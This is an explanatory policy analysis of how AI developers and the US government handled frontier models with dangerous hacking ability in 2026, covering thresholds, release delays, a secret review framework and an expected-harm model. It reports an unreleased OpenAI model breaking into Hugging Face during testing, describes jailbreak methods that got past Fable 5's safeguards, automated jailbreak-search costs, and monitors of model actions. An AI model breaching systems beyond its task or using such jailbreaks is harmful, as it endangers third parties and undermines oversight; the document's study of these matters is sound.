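OpenAI, by contrast, had a written threshold and followed it publicly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

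Earlier that summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Unlike the pause on non-compliant Astra work, which followed from OpenAI's cyber threshold, this pause was a reaction to an accident and would presumably have happened without a cyber threshold.

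OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that, as of 18 August, the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety research given priority. Automated monitors now watched the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and paged staff if they detected a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company accepted these delays and the extra computing before it had established that Astra was Critical.

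OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were reaching levels the company had mostly imagined in 2023. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, after experts watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and chain them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September.

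OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model that reached Critical. It stopped some work and slowed more of it, but smaller-scale training continued throughout August. This could be defended on the grounds that OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached Critical until the end of the month. By then it had written new security requirements and judged that it met them. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI also said that safeguards for a Critical model must "robustly prevent" criminals from using it against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

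But OpenAI named no failure rate at which a safeguard would fall short of this. It also still measured Astra against its 2025 thresholds, although it had expected to update the framework before reaching this point. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before frontier training runs. So within four weeks the company drew up a standard, applied it to its own model and passed it. Its conduct roughly fits the wording of the framework, but someone reading the words "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected something different.

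At launch, the public could use Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders. It admitted that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, efforts by agencies and businesses to repair their own weaknesses.

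Public users and testers of Astra appear to be using the same model with different safeguards. This is a much weaker restriction than the one on Mythos Preview, where people outside the chosen companies had no account. A member of the public who wants Astra's withheld abilities can try to jailbreak it. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI had to rely on filters and account checks to catch it. OpenAI had tested these safeguards extensively, but on 9 September it added a caution to the alignment entry in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in all settings.

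OpenAI's stated reason for the delay combined capability and safeguards. It held Astra back because of the finding about the model's ability, and ended the delay 27 days after the first announcement, once it was confident in its safeguards. Under the framework, no level of hacking ability would have prevented a public release once OpenAI was satisfied with the protections. This may have made the company more candid. Karnofsky complained that staff play down a model's abilities when a high result would stop the company, but OpenAI could announce a Critical result knowing that it would delay the release by weeks rather than stop the company.

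### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and give it a limited release (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026).

"Safety concerns" could refer to dangerous ability, weak safeguards or bad behaviour, the last of which had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, as it confirmed two days earlier. Google's framework doesn't narrow this down much. A limited release would make sense if Argon had reached the cyber level and Google had not finished its safety case. It would make equal sense if Google had not completed its assessment, since the framework allows small releases to trusted testers in the meantime. The restriction alone is therefore not enough to count Argon as a second case like Mythos Preview.

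### Anthropic's November delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company was holding back its latest model. In an essay quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic gave its researchers six more weeks, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

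The stated objection here is inadequate safeguards, which better classifiers would resolve. Capability matters indirectly, because Anthropic requires better classifiers for a stronger model, but Amodei did not suggest that the model was too capable to release. In April, by contrast, Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview because it feared the model's hacking ability.

Classifiers that block harmful requests from customers would do little about a model that oversteps while an employee is using it. Anthropic treated this as a separate problem and delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It also planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

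Anthropic did all this nine months after it stopped promising to pause. Defenders of the February change can fairly say that the company held back a valuable product though no rule forced it to, and Amodei presented the delay as an example that might persuade other developers. But he also wrote that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he favoured legislation that would let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted. The delay illustrates why he might want that, since Anthropic itself set the standard that its classifiers failed to meet and will decide in January whether they meet it.

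## How the US government came to review models before launch

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the rules for reviewing models before launch, the US government forced two Anthropic models offline and got OpenAI to limit one of its own. Officials finished the rules by 1 August but did not publish them. Amodei argued for a federal body that could decide on pauses later, in November.

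The Trump administration initially opposed this kind of oversight. On its first day in office, it revoked a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the administration's attitude. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", but he also saw some truth in the warning (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

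By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block their release. Infighting over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be then delayed it for weeks. According to Chatham House, lobbying reportedly cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30.

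### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave three bodies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

Section 3 of the order required them to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

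The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company could use it to ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules protecting the company's secrets and intellectual property. The two would then choose together which trusted partners got the model early.

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before the public launch. The government gets access first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and the public's.

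The order covers models based only on a capability it names, but the required level and the evidence for it are classified. Coverage has surprisingly mild consequences, since a developer that takes part only has to give officials early access to the model and discuss partners with them. Section 3 doesn't provide for officials to refuse a release, and it doesn't mention safeguards against misuse.

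The order also supports using these models for cyber defense. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse where government and industry find flaws and coordinate patches.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

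### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK government's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

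Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Officials say they tried to persuade Anthropic before issuing the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's statement did not mention any such request.

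At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to have a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

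Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its statement and Reuters date the shutdown to the same evening, but Chatham House puts it a day later.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power under the 2018 export law before. Others doubted that the law covers models that customers use remotely. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to.

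The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside experts mostly took its side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. Within two days, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

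Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but the same prompt might also have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 could have found flaws that weaker models miss. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It said Amazon's method got into this margin but did not reach the abilities it protects. Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

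Officials may have had other worries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. The administration was already fighting Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the directive was motivated by concern about safety or by a wish to crush a disliked company.

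### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards now existed for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

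The version with fewer safeguards returned first. Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public, remained barred and offline for five more days. This order makes more sense if the main fear was of foreign spies. Almost anyone can sign up for a public chatbot, but a bank or government agency on Lutnick's list is unlikely to give Chinese military intelligence access to its account.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

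Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, tried both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the department's directive. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence either, but Anthropic still gave it only to approved US organisations while it discussed wider access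 with officials.

Anthropic also publicly committed to give designated officials early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It promised staff and computing power to help with the testing, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would at least have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department specific criteria to debate before the shutdown.

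### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release its next model, GPT-5.6, only as a limited preview because the government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick was also involved, and Axios' source said he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's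 Mythos* cited sources who said he had called Altman to warn him against a public release without that approval.

The preview began on 26 June with roughly 20 customers. OpenAI described the process more mildly than Altman's memo had, as sharing names with the government and getting feedback. The company called its participation voluntary, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said it accepted the preview because it was the surest path to a wide release within weeks.

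OpenAI had placed the model below its own Critical level for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a "phased release". That explanation doesn't quite fit with Altman's public post, in which he presented the preview as bad news and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

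One unnamed source, quoted by Axios, is the main evidence of officials' reasoning. The source said they had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The comparison is reasonable given OpenAI's own results on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, where Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But the same source also said that, with models this powerful, the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards.

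"Mythos-like" served as a makeshift capability threshold. It was defined by comparison with a competitor's product and specified no test, so OpenAI could hardly have predicted whether its model would count. It was also stricter than OpenAI's Critical level. Because the threshold is based on one model from April, it will cover more companies as they catch up.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released all three versions to the public two days later. A White House official disputed this description, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

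That correctly describes Executive Order 14409, but OpenAI experienced the process differently. The company said it had received a green light from government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI surely noticed them, but it had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

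Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them. Nextgov asked the company for more information, including whether it had altered the model itself, and got no reply before publishing *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026).

### A failed safeguard and a feared capability

The government appears to have had a different reason in each case. It acted against Fable 5 after someone got past the model's safeguards, and relented after Anthropic strengthened them. It limited GPT-5.6 before launch because it feared what the model could do, although no jailbreak had been reported.

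But capability was also a reason for the Fable directive. Several other models could do everything Amazon got Fable 5 to do, and the government did not act against them. Fable 5 differed because it had Mythos 5's abilities underneath its safeguards. The official who told Axios about the failed attempt to get a pause also said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by improving its filters.

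The directive also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design because Anthropic gave it only to chosen partners. A fear that some of those partners had links to China would explain its inclusion better than a jailbreak of Fable 5 would.

Safeguards also mattered for GPT-5.6. Axios' source mentioned them, and the government dropped its objection after two weeks of tests, talks and unspecified changes. Officials probably checked the model because of its "Mythos-like" ability and were satisfied with the results. If that ability alone had been reason enough to keep the model from the public, it would still have been reason enough on 9 July, unless OpenAI had reduced it in the meantime. Neither case, then, seems to show the government restricting a model for its capability alone.

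The two interventions differed more clearly in timing and force. OpenAI received a request before launch and delayed a product that nobody yet relied on for 13 days. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties three days after launch, for a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, so its request to that company makes it less likely that it acted against Anthropic purely out of spite. The quarrel may still have made officials harsher toward Anthropic.

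### The framework of August 2026

Trump's order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August, a White House official said it had been finished on time but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with invited companies, including those three and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

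Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on these meetings, whom Axios interviewed for *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. This definition is looser than the order's, which ties coverage to cyber capability and a threshold. The NSA's classified threshold may make the definition more precise, but only for people allowed to see it.

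During the 30-day review, the framework limits which employees can use the model. The model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who gets access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release. Reviewers can then test roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But by then the developer has paid for the training and probably planned the launch, so any objection will be expensive. A review just before launch also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as OpenAI's model breaking into Hugging Face during testing. Chatham House argues that restricting models immediately before release also does nothing to slow the development of stronger ones.

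The framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. On safety grounds this is backwards, because nobody can undo an open release. The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to them.

The people briefed did not know who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. In early June, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of the export controls.

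### The dispute over secrecy

The order makes the cyber benchmark classified, and Axios reported that the threshold is classified as well. The order does not classify the framework, and policymakers had expected to read it. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration was therefore free to withhold the framework, but the official's answer does not explain why it wanted to. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the White House did not answer when asked for its reasons.

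There are decent reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the test could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which hacking skills worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to the procedural rules, such as who conducts a review, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal.

The Atlantic Council takes a similar position. It accepts that some technical details may need to stay secret but wants the government to publish its criteria for restricting a company. These would include the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity that separates a fixable bug from an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. It argues that companies can't plan around an unpublished standard. It also thinks published criteria would have shown whether Amazon's findings justified the June directive.

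People who disagree about AI regulation have all opposed the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same criticism of the executive order in June, before the framework existed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

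A more practical objection is that secrecy could defeat a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not submit their models, because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The large companies helped to shape the draft, and officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

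The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could play favourites. It could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's launch while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because neither the rules nor the list of partners is public. The roughly 20 companies that first received GPT-5.6 were also unnamed at the time.

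The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave their own reasons for the models they held back later in the year, but those reasons don't show whether officials also wanted the delays. The public learned of the government's request about GPT-5.6 because journalists found out about Altman's memo and OpenAI then confirmed the request.

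## Restricting for capability alone, or for the risk left after safeguards

In June 2026, US officials worried both about what Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could do and about whether their safeguards would hold. These worries can lead to different decisions about the same model. Under a rule based on capability alone, a developer must hold back a model that is too good at hacking, however good its filters are, but under a rule based on the risk left after safeguards, the developer can release it once the filters are good enough.

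The argument for restricting on ability alone goes like this:

1. Above some level, a model's hacking ability enables severe harm.
2. Nobody can rely on the safeguards around a released model.
3. Attackers may do the harm before the developer withdraws the model.
4. So reaching that level justifies restricting the model, whatever its safeguards.

### Ability and severe harm

Tests suggest that the strongest models of 2026 have dangerous capabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report by the security company Irregular, describes how the model found a previously unknown memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest. OpenAI tested Astra, with its advanced cyber functions available, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code.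 During the test, Astra found two more, undisclosed flaws and used them in an exploit.

But defenders can use the same ability. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He also thinks skilled attackers have little to gain, because a well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. He adds that AI models good at tricking people have been widely available for a few years and haven't transformed crime.

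These are good reasons to doubt that a more capable model always makes the world less safe. But the point about skilled teams has little bearing on most company thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that these thresholds focus on attackers with little skill and generally don't address how the most skilled groups would use a model. If a novice can do what only an expert team could do before, the number of capable attackers rises even if the expert teams gain nothing. The comparison with trickery is also imperfect, because writing a deceptive email was always easy, whereas finding a zero-day in a hardened browser took rare skill.

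A harder problem is that the level of capability that is dangerous changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same ability gives them nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A threshold set at a fixed ability will therefore become too strict as defenders catch up, unless someone keeps revising it.

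### How well safeguards hold

By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The developer Anthropic wrote in June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

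However, some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. AISI's report compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for some kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours. Davies found only a weak relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation), and he attributed the gains to engineering work. Developers therefore can't expect a model to resist jailbreaks better just because it is more capable.

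*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber or chemical weapons. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their components, built a tool that recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. The estimates assume that the attacker uses this tool.

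Finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

That is a lot of money for a teenager, but a ransomware gang could easily afford it. FAR.AI warns that its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. With some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The study therefore provides good evidence that developers can make attacks much more expensive, but much less evidence about whether the best safeguards would stop a well-funded professional.

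Developers search for weaknesses in their safeguards on a larger scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In October, Anthropic reported on an automated system that attacked its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system's results with the best that people had submitted for cash rewards, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for people.

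Automated testing of this kind lets a company fix many holes before launch. It also suggests that a criminal group with enough computing power could search for holes quickly, although, unlike the company's testers, the group would risk losing its accounts with each attempt. The companies also have a conflict of interest, because they are testing products they want to sell. Anthropic found in November that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for its next model. That finding makes its testing more credible, but it also shows that safeguards can lag behind a model's capabilities.

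No safeguard is certain to hold, but a rule that ignored safeguards would treat a model whose safeguards were broken for $24 the same as one that resisted every attack in the same test.

### Harm before withdrawal

Developers try to stop dangerous answers from reaching an attacker, because closing the attacker's account afterward doesn't take back a zero-day exploit. OpenAI runs classifiers while GPT-5.6 is writing an answer. In higher-risk cases, the classifiers can pause the answer while a larger model checks the conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if the larger model classifies it as breaking the rules. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations.

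Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it says causes real problems with customers. A developer could also use such records to identify the flaw an attacker had found and warn whoever maintains the software. Saxe expects such monitoring to drive serious attackers to open-weight models, where nobody is watching them.

These measures work only if the developer notices the attack. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier isn't flagged, and the developer may learn of it only when someone uses the exploit. Attackers also have more reason to risk being monitored when a closed model is clearly better than anything they can download. The danger of acting too late is therefore greatest for the first model to reach a new level of capability.

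The danger also depends on the kind of attack. An attacker needs a model only briefly to produce an exploit, but may need it for days to work through a company's network. The developer can stop the network attack partway through by closing the account. Thresholds for autonomous attacks and for finding zero-days therefore shouldn't assume that a delay in closing the account is equally dangerous.

### Why developers judge the residual risk

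OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise that safeguards will stop every attack. OpenAI says it aims to make prohibited hacking "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable" while leaving the model useful for defence. Anthropic tries to ensure that a jailbreak either unlocks very little or takes a great deal of effort to find, and relies on monitoring to catch the rest. It argued that these measures made the risk from Fable 5 comparable to that from models already on the market. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

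When the government acted against Fable 5 over one narrow jailbreak, Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong objection to requiring unbreakable safeguards. Every model has some jailbreak, so the requirement would ban weak models along with strong ones.

This objection is weaker against a capability threshold. A government could accept that all safeguards fail sometimes and restrict only the few models above a very high level of ability, so most releases would continue. To object to that rule, Anthropic would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough even for those few models, or that withholding the models does more harm than good.

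Withholding a model might not help, because attackers can choose between models. If one model refuses an attacker's request, FAR.AI expects the attacker to try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest safeguards around any model of similar ability. This argument didn't apply to Mythos Preview in April if, as Anthropic believed, no public model could match it.

The two views also overlap in practice. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. Because these include access control, someone who judges residual risk can also favour a partner-only release, as a very strong safeguard. But better filters can end a restriction based on residual risk, while one based on capability alone should last until defenders have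 caught up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei had argued for slowing the growth of capability itself so that risk prevention could keep up. The two positions are consistent. Good safeguards may make a given model acceptable, but developers have less time to build them when progress is faster.

### Expected harm

The same formula can express both views:

**expected harm = attempts × chance a safeguard fails × chance of success × damage**

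The chance of success is the chance that an attack works once the attacker has the model's help, and the damage is the average per successful attack. An attempt means one attacker's whole effort against one target, rather than a single prompt, because attackers try again. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who sent 100 prompts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past them.

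As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 attackers each try once in a year to get a model's help, the safeguards fail 1% of the time, and 30% of the attackers who get help carry out a successful attack. Then 10 attackers get help and 3 succeed. If each successful attack causes $30 million in damage, the total is $90 million. But if one attacker finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, nearly all 1,000 get help, the number of successful attacks approaches 300, and the damage approaches $9 billion.

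| Situation | Attempts | Safeguard failure | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail separately | 1,000 | 1% | 3 |
| A universal jailbreak spreads | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 300 |
| The developer blocks the jailbreak after a tenth of the year | 1,000 | Nearly 100% at first, then 1% | About 33 |
| Only vetted partners have the model, and the jailbreak spreads | 10 | Nearly 100% | 3 |

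The table assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year, but a public jailbreak would attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, so the figures in the second and third rows are probably too low. In the last row, vetting keeps the number of attempts small without improving the filters, so the worst case for the restricted model is no worse than the ordinary case for the public one.

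The dispute is largely about whether failures are independent. If they are, the developer can plan around the 1% figure. If one discovery can defeat the safeguards for everyone, the chance of that discovery matters more. If that chance is q, and any such jailbreak appears at the start of the year and is never blocked, the expected number of successful attacks is about 3 + 297q. A 1% chance of such a jailbreak doubles the expected number to about 6, and a 10% chance raises it to about 33. A test that reports the share of requests blocked doesn't measure q.

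Layers of safeguards raise the same issue. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful cyber requests. If a separate classifier caught nine tenths of those, regardless of wording, 0.85% would get through. If every wording that got past the model also got past the classifier, the figure would stay at 8.5%. At the same 30% success rate, 1,000 such attempts would lead to about 3 successful attacks in the first case and about 26 in the second.

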